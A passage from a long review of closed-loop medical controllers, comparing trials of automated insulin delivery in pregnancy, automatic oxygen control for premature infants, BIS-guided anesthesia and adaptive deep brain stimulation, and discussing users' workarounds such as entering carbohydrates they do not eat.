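Most AID algorithms were not designed to target the range recommended in pregnancy, 63–140 mg/dL. In its normal mode, Control-IQ treats a forecast of 150 mg/dL as on target, which is too high for a pregnant woman. Sleep mode narrows the target range but also turns off automatic correction doses, according to Lakshman and colleagues. Insulin needs also change greatly during pregnancy, so settings that work at 12 weeks may deliver far too little insulin at 32.

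*Closed-loop systems* reports that CamAPS FX can target glucose as low as 80 mg/dL, while most commercial systems cannot target below 100. In the AiDAPT trial, 124 women in the United Kingdom used either CamAPS FX or standard insulin treatment with a CGM. *HbA1c improvement in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes* lists recommended personal targets of 4.5–5.0 mmol/L, or about 81–90 mg/dL.

The CRISTAL trial, which Katrien Benhalima and colleagues published in 2024, tested the MiniMed 780G in 95 women in Belgium and the Netherlands. CIRCUIT, reported in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (2025), tested Control-IQ in 91 women in Canada and Australia.

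| | AiDAPT | CRISTAL | CIRCUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | CamAPS FX | MiniMed 780G | Control-IQ |
| Lowest target (mg/dL) | 80 | 100 | 112.5 |
| Average HbA1c at the start | 7.7% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Time at 63–140 with AID | 68.2% | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| Time at 63–140 with standard care | 55.6% | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| Adjusted gain (percentage points) | 10.5 | 1.9, not significant | 12.5 |
| Effect on lows | No more time below range | 1.3 points less time below range | One severe low, against none |

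The lowest available target does not explain the gains, since CIRCUIT had the highest target and the largest gain, while AiDAPT had the lowest target and a smaller gain. Results for the women using AID differed by no more than 3 percentage points across the three trials, while those for the standard-care groups differed by up to 13. CRISTAL's small gain is therefore due more to its comparison group doing well than to poor results with the 780G.

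The women in CRISTAL had much less room to improve. Their average HbA1c was already 6.5%, and almost all of them used pumps. The protocol *AiDAPT* excluded women with an HbA1c below 6.5%, so many women like those in CRISTAL could not have joined that trial. The 780G uses a different make of sensor from the other two systems, which may also have contributed. A sensor that reads a few points high would move many readings above 140.

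The target may still matter. Among women using AID, time in range was highest with the lowest available target and lowest with the highest target, although differences this small between separate trials could easily have other causes. CRISTAL's secondary results are consistent with the target having been too high for some women. Women using the 780G spent less time with low glucose and 6.6 percentage points more of the night in range, but had no clear gain in time in range over the whole day.

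A controller aiming for 100 mg/dL can substantially lower the glucose of a hypothetical woman who averages 150. If another woman already averages 110 through constant effort, the same controller will cut her insulin whenever her glucose heads below 100, which prevents lows but may add highs. The lower a woman's glucose is at the start, the more the controller's lowest target matters, so a trial's population can determine whether the target appears to make a difference.

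The Cambridge algorithm's history provides a little more evidence. According to an Italian position statement, *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, researchers tested an initial version in several small studies and a modified version with adaptable targets in AiDAPT. In an early study of 16 women, summarized by Lakshman and colleagues, day-and-night use reduced low glucose but left overall control about the same. That result resembles CRISTAL's, while the version with adaptable targets produced a large gain in time in range. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the early study was tiny and AiDAPT enrolled different women.

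A system's doses also depend on more than its lowest target. The women in CIRCUIT relied on sleep mode and increasingly aggressive settings, and some AID users enter carbohydrate they haven't eaten to get more insulin. These workarounds may explain how a controller designed for other patients did nearly as well as one with pregnancy targets. None of the three trials isolated the effect of the target, which would require assigning women on the same system, with the same sensor and support, to different targets, such as 85 or 100 mg/dL.

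The trials support offering AID to pregnant women whose glucose is well above the recommended range, even if the system has no pregnancy target. There is a stronger reason to choose a system with a lower target for women who already have tight control, but it comes more from how controllers work than from a direct comparison. In all three trials, women using AID averaged less than the 70% goal for time in range.

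### Birth outcomes

None of the three trials was large enough to determine reliably whether AID protects mothers and babies. Medical Dialogues' *Closed-Loop Insulin System Improves Glucose Control in Pregnant Women* notes that CIRCUIT lacked the statistical power to evaluate outcomes for mothers or newborns. The CIRCUIT investigators report that complications related to high glucose affect half of pregnancies in women with type 1 diabetes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 50% to 40%, a trial would need about 390 women in each group, or 780 in total. The three trials together enrolled 310.

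Perinatal death is rarer, so studying it would require an even larger trial. *HbA1c improvement in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes* cites British population data in which women who entered the third trimester with an HbA1c above 6.5% had three times the risk of losing the baby around birth. In AiDAPT, automated insulin delivery lowered HbA1c late in pregnancy by 0.3 percentage points. If high glucose causes most of the extra risk, that reduction should save some lives, but differences in income, smoking or access to care may also explain part of the risk.

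Time in range rose in AiDAPT and CIRCUIT by well over the 5–7 percentage points that earlier studies linked to healthier newborns, so a real benefit is likely. The FDA relied on CIRCUIT's glucose results when it cleared Control-IQ+ for pregnancy in 2026. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) describes those results as about three more hours a day in range. Waiting for a trial of birth outcomes would have denied many women a useful treatment for years. But the glucose results can't show whether aiming for 85 mg/dL instead of 112.5 leads to healthier babies, or whether any added benefit outweighs the risk of severe lows in the mother.

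### Sleep, effort and satisfaction

The objective functions described earlier contain terms for glucose and insulin, but none for being woken, counting carbohydrate or replacing a failed infusion set. Researchers assess these burdens in trials with questionnaires and interviews, usually as secondary outcomes. Lakshman and colleagues found that quality of life improved with AID in some trials but not in others. In the comparison of the two MiniMed systems, the 780G reduced high glucose and improved satisfaction with glucose monitoring, but did not change diabetes distress or confidence in handling lows.

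Parents of young children may benefit most. Those whose very young children used CamAPS FX said they slept better, worried less and felt able to leave their child with other people. Some went back to full-time work.

The Italian position statement describes less fear of lows at night, less daily work and a greater sense of normality among pregnant women using automated insulin delivery. Women in the AiDAPT trial could also adjust the system to how they felt, which a glucose sensor cannot measure. *Listening to Women*, an interview study from the trial, explains that they could raise or lower background insulin by about a third for up to 12 hours, for example when nausea kept them from eating.

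Satisfaction scores in these trials may be biased because everyone knew which treatment they had. In the Montreal trial, the average score was 28.2 after the controller and 26.9 after the usual pump. People who volunteer to test a new device may be inclined to like it, so such a small difference is weak evidence that the controller was more satisfying.

Automation can also add work. In the iLet trial, 53 of the 219 iLet users made unscheduled visits, compared with 9 of the 107 people in usual care, and 9% of the iLet group stopped using the device before the trial ended. Part of the difference in visits comes from the trial's design, because people in usual care took their questions to their own doctors.

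Carbohydrate counting is still the most obvious effort that hybrid systems require of users. *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes* (Piazza, Laesser and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of adults who already used AID, 45% of whom called carbohydrate estimation a significant burden. Seven of the 42 who answered said they avoided certain meals because the carbohydrates were hard to judge. In a quiz with pictures of meals, the typical estimate was off by 44%.

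The researchers then gave half of their 44 participants an app that estimates a meal's contents from a photograph. After three weeks, time in range was 6.6 percentage points higher than in the group without the app, and time below range did not clearly change. The controllers and their targets stayed the same, yet the gain was more than half of Control-IQ's gain over a pump without automation. It is unclear how the app helped, since neither total insulin nor the amount of carbohydrate people entered changed significantly. Participants used the app less over time, and the benefit disappeared when they stopped.

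Controllers that need no meal announcements remove this work but control glucose somewhat less well. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a trial of CamAPS HX in 24 teenagers whose HbA1c was above target. For a teenager who rarely doses for meals, such a system may improve both glucose and daily life. Someone who counts carbohydrates carefully and spends 80% of the time in range would probably lose some glucose control, and only that person can decide whether the freedom is worth the loss.

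## Trials of closed-loop oxygen, anesthesia and brain stimulation

Oxygen, anesthetic drugs and electrical stimulation act within seconds or minutes, far faster than insulin delivered under the skin, so a controller can correct a wrong dose almost at once. If slow control were the main cause of the problems with insulin controllers, controllers for these therapies should largely avoid them.

### Oxygen for premature babies

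Babies born before 28 weeks of pregnancy often need extra oxygen because their lungs are immature. Too little oxygen can kill them, while too much can harm the lungs and cause retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the eye that sometimes leads to blindness. Nurses adjust the percentage of oxygen in the gas the baby breathes to keep oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen, within a target range. They monitor saturation with a pulse oximeter, a light sensor on the skin that estimates it. The reading is a poor guide to excess oxygen because once nearly all the hemoglobin is carrying oxygen, the reading barely rises as blood oxygen increases.

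Doctors have disagreed about how much oxygen to give premature babies since the 1950s, when they learned that unrestricted oxygen was damaging babies' eyes and began to ration it. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* cites an estimate that rationing caused 16 additional deaths for every case of blindness it prevented, although a later meta-analysis of early trials found no increase in mortality. Two larger trials, published in 2000 and 2003, tested saturations of 95% and above in older premature babies. According to *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, the higher levels worsened lung outcomes or prolonged the need for oxygen, without the expected benefits. Doctors still had to choose between target saturations in the upper 80s and the lower 90s.

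Five research groups then planned similar trials of that choice and agreed in advance to pool their data in a project called NeOProM. *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability* (Askie, Darlow and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 4,965 infants born before 28 weeks. Each trial randomly assigned infants to a saturation of 85–89% or 91–95%. The researchers altered the oximeters so that staff wouldn't know which target an infant had. Staff aimed for a displayed value of 88–92% in both groups, but the display was three points too high in the lower-target group and three points too low in the higher-target group, so a baby whose monitor showed 90% was at 87% or 93%.

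| Outcome | Target 85–89% | Target 91–95% |
|---|---|---|
| Death or major disability by about age two | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| Death | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| Severe necrotizing enterocolitis (a bowel disease) | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Treatment for retinopathy | 10.9% | 14.9% |

For every 1,000 infants, the lower oxygen range meant about 40 fewer treated for the eye disease retinopathy and 28 more deaths. Few parents would accept that tradeoff, especially as the two groups had similar rates of severe visual loss. Treatment probably saved the sight of many babies with retinopathy. Askie and colleagues warn against applying the findings where hospitals cannot screen for and treat the disease. In such places, more of the extra cases under the higher range would lead to blindness.

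The main outcome, death or major disability, did not differ significantly between the groups. This outcome gives death the same weight as deafness or a low score on a developmental test, and the many disabilities diluted the difference in deaths. Death alone was a secondary outcome, and the difference in deaths would not remain significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. But the difference was consistent across the five trials and is the best available guide to which range is safer.

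Hospitals responded by changing their oxygen saturation limits. *Pulse oximeter saturation target limits for preterm infants*, a survey of European intensive care units, found that most had recently done so, typically raising their limits by 3 to 5 points. The units still used 40 different ranges, and only 28% used the most common one, 90–95%.

### Automatic oxygen control

Staff struggle to maintain any of these ranges, because a premature baby's saturation can fall and recover many times an hour. An automatic controller reads the oximeter continuously and adjusts the oxygen. Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough (2025), in *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support*, reviewed 16 studies of babies who were, at least in part, breathing without a ventilator tube. In most of them, babies spent more time in the target range with automatic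 control. A meta-analysis they cite found a gain of 15 percentage points for such babies, larger than the gain in the main Control-IQ trial.

Automatic control did not always reduce low saturation, the more dangerous side. In one randomized trial of very small babies, it raised time in range from 33% to 58% over 12 hours, almost entirely by cutting time above 95% saturation from 54.8% to 26.5%. Time below 85% rose from 11% to 14%, and the NeOProM results might make a clinician hesitate over that trade. But long episodes of low saturation became less frequent, and these may matter more than the total time. Salverda, Oldenburger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated oxygen control for very preterm infants and neurodevelopmental outcome*, note that an analysis of one NeOProM trial linked poor development particularly to episodes longer than a minute. Time in range does not distinguish one ten-minute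 episode from twenty thirty-second episodes.

Blood saturation is also only a proxy for oxygen in the organs. Kaltsogianni and colleagues describe a study of 15 infants in which time in range rose from 69.1% to 76.3% with automatic control, but oxygen levels in brain tissue were no steadier.

The FiO2-C trial, reported by Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, is the largest test of whether any of these controllers improve health. At 32 hospitals in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, they randomly assigned 1,082 infants to routine care by staff, either alone or with an automatic oxygen controller added. The main outcome was death or any of three serious diseases of the bowel, lungs or eyes.

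| Outcome | Automatic control | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious disease | 39% | 41% |
| Death | 9% | 9% |
| Necrotizing enterocolitis | 5% | 7% |
| Chronic lung disease | 21% | 23% |
| Severe retinopathy | 18% | 19% |

None of these differences is clear evidence of benefit. An earlier trial of 69 ventilated infants had found less chronic lung disease with automatic control, but the much larger trial did not confirm this. Slow recruitment forced the investigators to stop early, so a moderate effect remains possible. If the true rate with manual control is 41%, their confidence interval allows a rate of about 31% to 46% with the controller. The trial might also show a benefit in its second main outcome, which *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* defines as death or impaired development at two years.

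A weakness of the composite outcome is that it counts severe eye disease the same as death. In NeOProM, the lower range led to more deaths and bowel disease but less eye disease, and fewer infants needed oxygen near their due date (such a need is a usual sign of chronic lung disease). A composite like the one in FiO2-C might therefore make the lower range look no worse than the higher one, despite the additional deaths.

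Franz and colleagues conclude that hospitals might consider automatic control a safe way to reduce staff workload. That is a reasonable goal, but it differs from improving infants' health. They also recorded four serious software incidents, none with apparent harm to an infant, and recommend testing algorithms before routine use. Critical Care Reviews' *save 02*, on a 2026 trial of automatic oxygen in American hospitals, makes a similar distinction for adults. It cautions that time within a saturation target is a process outcome and that fewer deaths or shorter stays need separate proof.

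### The bispectral index and closed-loop anesthesia

An anesthetic has to keep a patient unconscious without depressing the brain more than necessary. Nobody can measure unconsciousness directly, so many anesthesiologists use the bispectral index (BIS), a number that a monitor computes from brain waves recorded at the forehead. It runs from 100 in a fully awake person to 0 when the monitor detects no brain activity.

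*Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* gives the calculation behind the name:

B(f₁, f₂) = X(f₁) × X(f₂) × X*(f₁ + f₂)

Here X(f) is a complex number for the strength and timing of the brain wave at frequency f, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the timing. For waves at 4, 6 and 10 cycles per second, the products from successive stretches of recording add up if the timing of the fastest wave stays locked to that of the other two, and largely cancel if the three waves drift independently. The monitor combines this measure of coordination with simpler features of the signal, using a formula fitted to a large set of clinical data, so the index is a statistical summary of how sedated past patients with similar brain waves were.

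People usually lose consciousness at a BIS between 70 and 80. The standard target for surgery is 40–60, and values under 30 indicate anesthesia deep enough to put the patient at risk. In a closed-loop system, a controller uses BIS to adjust the dose of propofol, an intravenous anesthetic. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* reports a randomized trial comparing one such system with anesthesiologists who watched BIS and chose the drug concentration themselves. BIS was between 40 and 60 for 84.1% of the time with the controller and 79.9% without it, and the controller group had fewer episodes of overly deep anesthesia. The difference in time in range is less than eight minutes of a three-hour operation, so even a large benefit from being in range would be hard to detect in patients' recovery.

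### Lighter or deeper anesthesia

The argument about anesthetic depth began with a 2005 study by Monk and colleagues. *Depth of Anesthesia as a Risk Factor for Perioperative Morbidity* reports that the relative risk of death within a year was 1.244 for each hour a patient spent with a BIS below 45. If that risk compounds, three hours nearly double it. But a low reading may be a sign of illness rather than a cause of death. *Using bispectral index and cerebral oximetry to guide hemodynamic therapy* describes two analyses of patients from a single trial, in which long periods below 45 predicted poor outcomes after heart surgery but not after other surgery. The proposed explanation was that low values mark poor heart function or a complicated operation. Severity of illness confounded the sepsis records in the same way.

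Randomized trials avoid that problem, but their results conflict. The results below come from two reviews, *Perioperative neurocognitive disorders in older patients* and *Perioperative neurocognitive disorders*; a small trial, *BIS‐guided deep anesthesia decreases short‐term postoperative cognitive dysfunction and peripheral inflammation*; and a meta-analysis, *The effect of anesthetic depth on postoperative delirium in older adults*. Delirium, or sudden confusion, is common in older people after surgery.

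| Comparison | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS 50 or 35 | 655 | Delirium in 19% at 50 and 28% at 35; better thinking and memory a year later at 50 |
| BIS-guided or usual care | 1,232 | No reduction in cognitive impairment at 30 days |
| BIS 45–60 or 30–45 | 120 | Less short-term cognitive dysfunction with the deeper target |
| Lighter or deeper, three trials pooled | 6,949 | No clear difference in long-term deaths |

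The meta-analysis also found no overall reduction in delirium with lighter anesthesia. The choice of drug may help explain the disagreement. *Perioperative neurocognitive disorders* notes that most studies used inhaled anesthetics, alone or with intravenous ones, whereas two small trials that favored deeper anesthesia used only intravenous anesthetics. The same BIS value may reflect different brain states under different drugs. TrialX describes another randomized trial, Balanced-2, designed to test the effect of depth on delirium and later decline.

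The finding on deaths makes it unlikely that depth has a large effect on survival, and Monk's association is a weak reason to set a controller's target. Whether depth affects delirium is still unsettled. The standard zone of 40–60 includes values on both sides of 45, the cutoff the 120-patient trial used to separate deep from light anesthesia. A controller that held every patient at 42 and another that held every patient at 58 would both score 100% time in range, although researchers are still comparing those two treatments.

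### When the index misreads depth

The forehead sensors pick up electrical activity from muscles as well as from the brain, and warming machines can also disturb the reading. *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* describes an experiment in which other researchers gave suxamethonium, which paralyzes muscles, to three awake volunteers. Their bispectral index fell, although they had received no anesthetic. The paper's own study found the reverse in patients going under anesthesia. The drug first makes muscles twitch, and the patients' index jumped before falling again. The paper raises the concern that clinicians would mistake the jump for returning consciousness and give more anesthetic.

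A person can recognize the twitching and wait, but a controller that responds only to the index would give more propofol to a patient who doesn't need it. The opposite error, giving too little, is worse. If a paralyzed patient began to wake up and the lack of muscle activity kept the index low, the controller could reduce the anesthetic further while the patient was unable to move or speak. Closed-loop anesthesia therefore needs dose limits that do not depend on the index, just as an insulin pump needs limits that still hold when its sensor is wrong.

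### Beta waves and adaptive brain stimulation

Parkinson's disease slows movement, stiffens the muscles and often causes tremor. The drug levodopa relieves these symptoms, but each dose wears off, and too much treatment can cause dyskinesias, or involuntary writhing movements. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes on each side of the brain, in one of two small areas involved in movement, and an implanted device sends pulses through them. Conventional devices keep the strength of stimulation constant, while adaptive ones vary it according to brain activity that the same electrodes record.

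The usual signal is beta power, the strength of rhythmic activity at 13–30 cycles per second in the tissue around the electrode. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) argues for using it because it is abnormally high when patients are off medication and falls when levodopa or stimulation brings relief. Beta power tracks slowness of movement best, stiffness less well, and tremor hardly at all. Across patients, it explains only about 17–20% of the variation in the severity of motor symptoms. That figure somewhat understates its value to a controller, which only compares a patient's beta power with the same patient's earlier readings.

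ADAPT-PD, the main trial of a commercial adaptive device, tested two algorithms, which Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*. In single-threshold mode, stimulation rises to an upper limit within a quarter of a second when beta power crosses a set level, and drops to a lower limit when beta power falls back below that level. Dual-threshold mode uses two levels with a zone between them. When beta power is above the zone, stimulation increases at a rate that would cover the full range in two and a half minutes. When beta power is below the zone, stimulation decreases at half that speed, and when it is inside the zone, stimulation stays constant.

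Suppose a patient's signal varies from 1.0 microvolt when medication is working to 2.0 when it has worn off. The single threshold would be 1.5 and the dual-threshold zone 1.2 to 1.8, by Koeglsperger and colleagues' rules of thumb. At a steady reading of 1.7, the single-threshold device stimulates at its upper limit, while the dual-threshold device keeps stimulation at its current level.

In earlier studies, devices could reduce stimulation to zero, and in at least one of these studies patients' symptoms sometimes returned. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD therefore set each patient's minimum stimulation at a level that still gave acceptable relief. The minimum also protects a patient whose beta reading is falsely low.

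### What ADAPT-PD found

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports a trial that enrolled 68 people who were already stable on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated both the single-threshold and dual-threshold modes of adaptive stimulation spent 30 days in each, in random order. Patients recorded in diaries the hours when their symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesias. The trial would succeed if, for at least half of the participants, these good hours fell by no more than a set amount compared with constant stimulation. In dual-threshold mode, 91% of participants stayed within that limit, as did 79% in single-threshold mode.

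Those percentages are less impressive than they sound. The investigators chose the final cutoff, a loss of less than two hours of good time a day, after the fact. Under that cutoff, a patient who lost an hour and a half every day counted as a success. The results also cover only the patients whom the researchers could evaluate, 40 in one mode and 35 in the other. The endpoint can support a claim that adaptive stimulation is tolerable, but not that it is better.

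The diaries showed mixed results. Good hours rose by about 1.4 a day on average with dual-threshold stimulation, but the standard deviation was 3 hours. Compared with constant stimulation, 22 people did better and 13 did worse in dual-threshold mode, while 13 did better and 16 did worse in single-threshold mode. Patients knew when they had switched from constant to adaptive stimulation, which may have influenced their entries. Single-threshold mode used about 15% less stimulation energy, although Koeglsperger and colleagues note that recording brain signals can raise power use by up to about 15%.

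About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries recorded fewer good hours with it. They may have valued steadier symptoms or fewer side effects at particular times of day, neither of which the diary measure captures. They may also have liked the idea of a newer treatment. Of the 45 people who entered the ten-month follow-up, 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation, but the follow-up excluded anyone who had gone back to constant stimulation. Quality-of-life scores did not change.

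*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports similar results from eight patients on dual-threshold stimulation. The group's overall well-being improved, but the improvement in movement was less certain. Six of the patients chose to keep this form of stimulation.

### Patients without a usable signal

In some people, the controller cannot get a usable brain signal. In ADAPT-PD, 11 of the 68 participants had no recorded signal that met the entry criteria. Electrical interference obscured the signal in six, it was too weak or at the wrong frequency in four, and the researchers collected no recording from one. Some doctors had checked for a signal before enrolling patients, so the true failure rate is probably higher. The rate also depends on the detection method. With patients on medication, clinicians found a usable peak in 85%, while an automatic detection program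 found one in 71%.

Even when a signal is present, heartbeats and body movements can add false beta power to the recording. If dyskinesias raised the reading, the device would increase stimulation, which could make the dyskinesias worse. The study of eight patients had to deal with this kind of faulty adjustment.

Beta power does not track tremor, yet patients with tremor did no worse than others in recent trials. The two ADAPT-PD modes also gave broadly similar results, although one reacts hundreds of times faster than the other. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that success may depend less on the algorithm than on some factor the approaches share. Careful setup could be one such factor, since every participant had hours of individual adjustment.

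Some patients may benefit more from a different signal than from a better algorithm. In a small blinded trial by Oehrn and colleagues, the device followed faster gamma waves, at about 60–90 cycles per second, which tracked the effect of medication more accurately than beta power did. Patients spent less time with their most bothersome symptoms, and other symptoms did not worsen.

No signal can determine which symptom should take priority, though. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes research on patients whose feet seem to freeze to the floor as they walk. Both constant and adaptive stimulation at 60 pulses a second improved their walking but not their slowness or tremor. A patient who falls often might reasonably want different settings from one who can't hold a cup.

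### Fast signals and slow outcomes

| Therapy | Signal responds within | Harm from a bad target appears | Who can object at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Seconds to minutes | Weeks to years later | Staff and parents |
| Anesthesia | Minutes | During surgery (waking), days later (delirium) or months later (death) | Staff |
| Adaptive stimulation | Under a second to minutes | Often the same day, as symptoms or side effects | The patient |
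| Insulin | An hour or more | Within hours (lows) or years later (eyes and kidneys) | The patient, unless asleep or confused |

A fast signal quickly shows whether a controller is holding its target, but it doesn't speed up finding out whether the target is right. A nurse can see a change in oxygen saturation within a minute. Researchers needed data from nearly 5,000 babies to detect that a six-point difference in saturation, sustained for weeks, changes the death rate by about three percentage points.

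Patients with adaptive stimulation can try a setting for a month and reject it. Their choice reflects factors the engineers left out, and in ADAPT-PD it revealed a mismatch that the diary scores would not have shown. A premature baby or a paralyzed surgical patient can't give that feedback, so the written target has to be right from the start, and trials need long follow-up to find problems that other patients would report. Patients' preferences are also limited because people cannot feel a slow harm such as early eye damage from diabetes.

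The NeOProM trials accidentally provided the closest thing to a test of better control with a bad target. During the trials, researchers discovered a calibration fault in the oximeters that could shift the saturations babies received, and three of the five trials switched to corrected software. With the original software, the risk of death was 6% higher in the low-saturation group, a difference that chance could explain. With the corrected software, it was 38% higher. If the correction let staff keep babies closer to the intended range, more accurate control made a harmful target deadlier. The investigators have argued at length over whether the software was responsible, and the comparison was one of hundreds, so the evidence is only suggestive. The explanation makes sense, though, because imprecise control around a bad target leaves some time at better values.

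With more reasonable targets, better control showed little clear benefit to patients. In the FiO2-C trial, automatic oxygen control did not clearly reduce death or disease, much as software that held glucose in a tight range in intensive care did not reduce deaths. Closed-loop anesthesia kept patients in a chosen BIS range for more of the time, but the link between that range and recovery is in doubt.

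A direct test would randomly assign babies both to a saturation range and to manual or automatic control. NeOProM needed about 5,000 infants to look for a four-point difference between two ranges. Testing whether automatic control changes that difference by four points would take roughly four times as many infants, or 20,000. By comparison, FiO2-C enrolled 1,082 in just over five years.

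## Observation of users in daily life

People who wear an insulin controller and disagree with its goal can immediately change the settings, enter false information or switch off the automation. Pump records document these actions in large numbers of people but rarely the reasons for them, so researchers also need interviews and food diaries.

### False carbohydrate entries

"Fake carbs" are carbohydrates that a user enters without eating them, so that the controller gives more insulin. Take the earlier example of a reading of 180 mg/dL with 1.5 units of insulin on board, where one unit lowers glucose by 40 and the controller adds half a unit to reach 100. If the pump is set to give one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate, a false entry of 10 grams works as follows:

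1. The controller adds the expected rise from the food, 40 mg/dL, to its forecast, which becomes 160.
2. It gives 1.5 units instead of 0.5 to bring the forecast down to 100.
3. No food arrives, so a total of three units acts on a glucose of 180 and lowers it to 60.
4. While glucose is falling, the forecast may still include a rise from food not yet absorbed, which can delay the cut in background insulin.
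5. Once the controller does cut background insulin, the extra dose is already under the skin and keeps working.

The same entry can give a good result if the pump's settings are wrong. If the user has become more resistant to insulin, so that one unit lowers glucose by only 25, the false entry brings glucose to 105, while an accurate one would leave it at 130.

A controller can compensate for only part of an excessive dose by giving less insulin afterward. *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* reports a trial that included overestimated meals. For a meal of 45 grams, the typical meal dose was 8.4 units with the overestimate and 4.8 without. The controller gave 4.3 units of background insulin instead of 5.7, which would offset about 40% of the excess, and most of that reduction came two to three hours after the meal. In the paper's simulations, overestimates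 did not increase time below 72 mg/dL, but this system could also give glucagon to raise glucose.

False entries can also distort the doses of a controller that adapts to its user. The iLet adjusts its meal doses based on past meals, and ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, warns that announcing a meal only to correct high glucose disrupts this adaptation and makes low glucose more likely.

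It is hard to tell how common it is for users to enter carbohydrates they don't eat, because the pump records a false entry the same way as a real meal. *Does minimed 780G™ insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* (Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared pump entries with three-day food diaries from 29 children, adolescents and young adults in Turkey. After three months of automated dosing, participants entered an average of 221 grams of carbohydrate a day but recorded eating 185 in their diaries. After six months, the figures were 230 and 184.

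The researchers suspect that participants were making up for meals they had forgotten to enter, and advise against "tricking the system". But they did not ask participants for their reasons, and people often leave food out of diaries. The paper's figures from before automation are also inconsistent, so it is unclear whether the gap appeared only after automation began.

Other users don't announce every meal, although the 780G's instructions require it. The manufacturer, MiniMed (2026), reports that users with the recommended settings still averaged 76.3% time in range on days with a missed meal dose. Some of these users forgot, while others may have decided to accept slightly higher glucose in exchange for less work.

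### Adjusting for the menstrual cycle

Hormones can change how much insulin a woman needs from one week to the next, and no glucose target accounts for that. For *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* (2022), Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues interviewed 12 women with type 1 diabetes who used open-source systems. All had noticed changes over the cycle, and ten regularly adjusted their settings. After ovulation, some needed up to 35% more insulin. When their periods began, five reduced their insulin by 10–30%, while four increased it by 10–20%. A single automatic rule for all of them would therefore have made glucose control worse for some.

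Nine of the women used temporary profiles, which raise or lower all the dosing settings by a chosen percentage. Only two used fake carbs, both in addition to the profiles. One had tried changing every setting without success. She now changed her background rate first and added fake carbs if that wasn't enough, because the algorithm then "reacts a little more aggressively".

These women had difficulty because the system's estimate of how well insulin worked was out of date. A locked target can't explain their false entries, since they could set almost any target. One woman recorded the first day of her period in a field meant for the age of the insulin in her pump, because this displayed her cycle alongside her glucose. Seven wanted separate settings for each phase of the cycle, but another participant pointed out that many women's cycles are too irregular for a schedule.

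Many of the women interviewed were also cautious, waiting for several days of rising glucose before increasing their insulin because acting too early could cause a low. Mewes and colleagues recruited participants through social media and online support groups. Every participant had used her system for at least a year, and less experienced users might make riskier adjustments.

### False entries as professional advice

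Some doctors recommend that pregnant women using the 780G enter "fake carbs", carbohydrate they don't eat, to get more insulin. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, gives a fasting glucose goal of 70–95 mg/dL, but the 780G's lowest target is 100. Its SmartGuard algorithm also reduces a meal dose when it predicts low glucose, and the user cannot turn that feature off. The statement recommends a more aggressive carbohydrate ratio but says this is often not enough, so it also describes entering 10–70% more carbohydrate than the meal contains, depending on the stage of pregnancy and the woman's sensitivity to insulin.

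For a 50-gram meal at one unit per 5 grams, the woman would enter 55 to 85 grams, which would raise the calculated dose from 10 units to between 11 and 17, before any reduction by the pump. If her glucose then tends to go low, the statement suggests a second workaround of setting a temporary higher target, starting 60 to 90 minutes after the meal, to stop automatic corrections for an hour or two.

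The advice differs between systems:

| System | Open way to request more insulin | Advice on fake carbs in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | None at meals; the user cannot change the suggested dose | Add 10–70% at meals; possible at bedtime |
| Control-IQ | Manual correction dose | Do not rely on them after meals; possible at bedtime |
| CamAPS FX | "Boost" mode or a manual correction dose | Do not rely on them after meals |
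| Omnipod 5 | Manual correction dose | Possible at bedtime, or at least 2–3 hours after a meal |

Users of the 780G have no other option, which helps explain the mealtime advice. Users of Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 can give themselves a correction dose, so a lack of options doesn't explain the bedtime suggestion for those systems.

ADCES tells 780G users not to enter fake carbs, because doing so raises the risk of lows and makes glucose more variable. The Italian advice is for pregnant women, who have a stricter glucose goal, a strong reason to reach it within months, and ideally a specialist team checking their results. But it is expert opinion, based on clinical experience and small case series, and no randomized trial has tested a structured version of the method.

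Professionals who recommend false input are in effect saying that the controller's goal is wrong for the patient and that they have no better way to change it. The recommendation is defensible if high glucose would otherwise threaten the baby, but it makes the records inaccurate. A dietitian would see food that the woman never ate, and a doctor who used the log to adjust her carbohydrate ratio could get it wrong. If she kept entering false input after the birth, when insulin needs fall abruptly, the extra insulin could be dangerous.

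CamAPS FX's Boost mode offers a more honest alternative, because it increases insulin delivery without adding imaginary food to the forecast.

### Chosen targets in pump data

The 780G offers targets of 100, 110 and 120 mg/dL, and users can set the active insulin time from two to eight hours. The manufacturer recommends 100 mg/dL and two hours, the most aggressive combination. In data from Medtronic (2025), then MiniMed's parent company, only 6,531 (6%) of 101,629 users in Europe, the Middle East and Africa kept each recommended setting at least 95% of the time.
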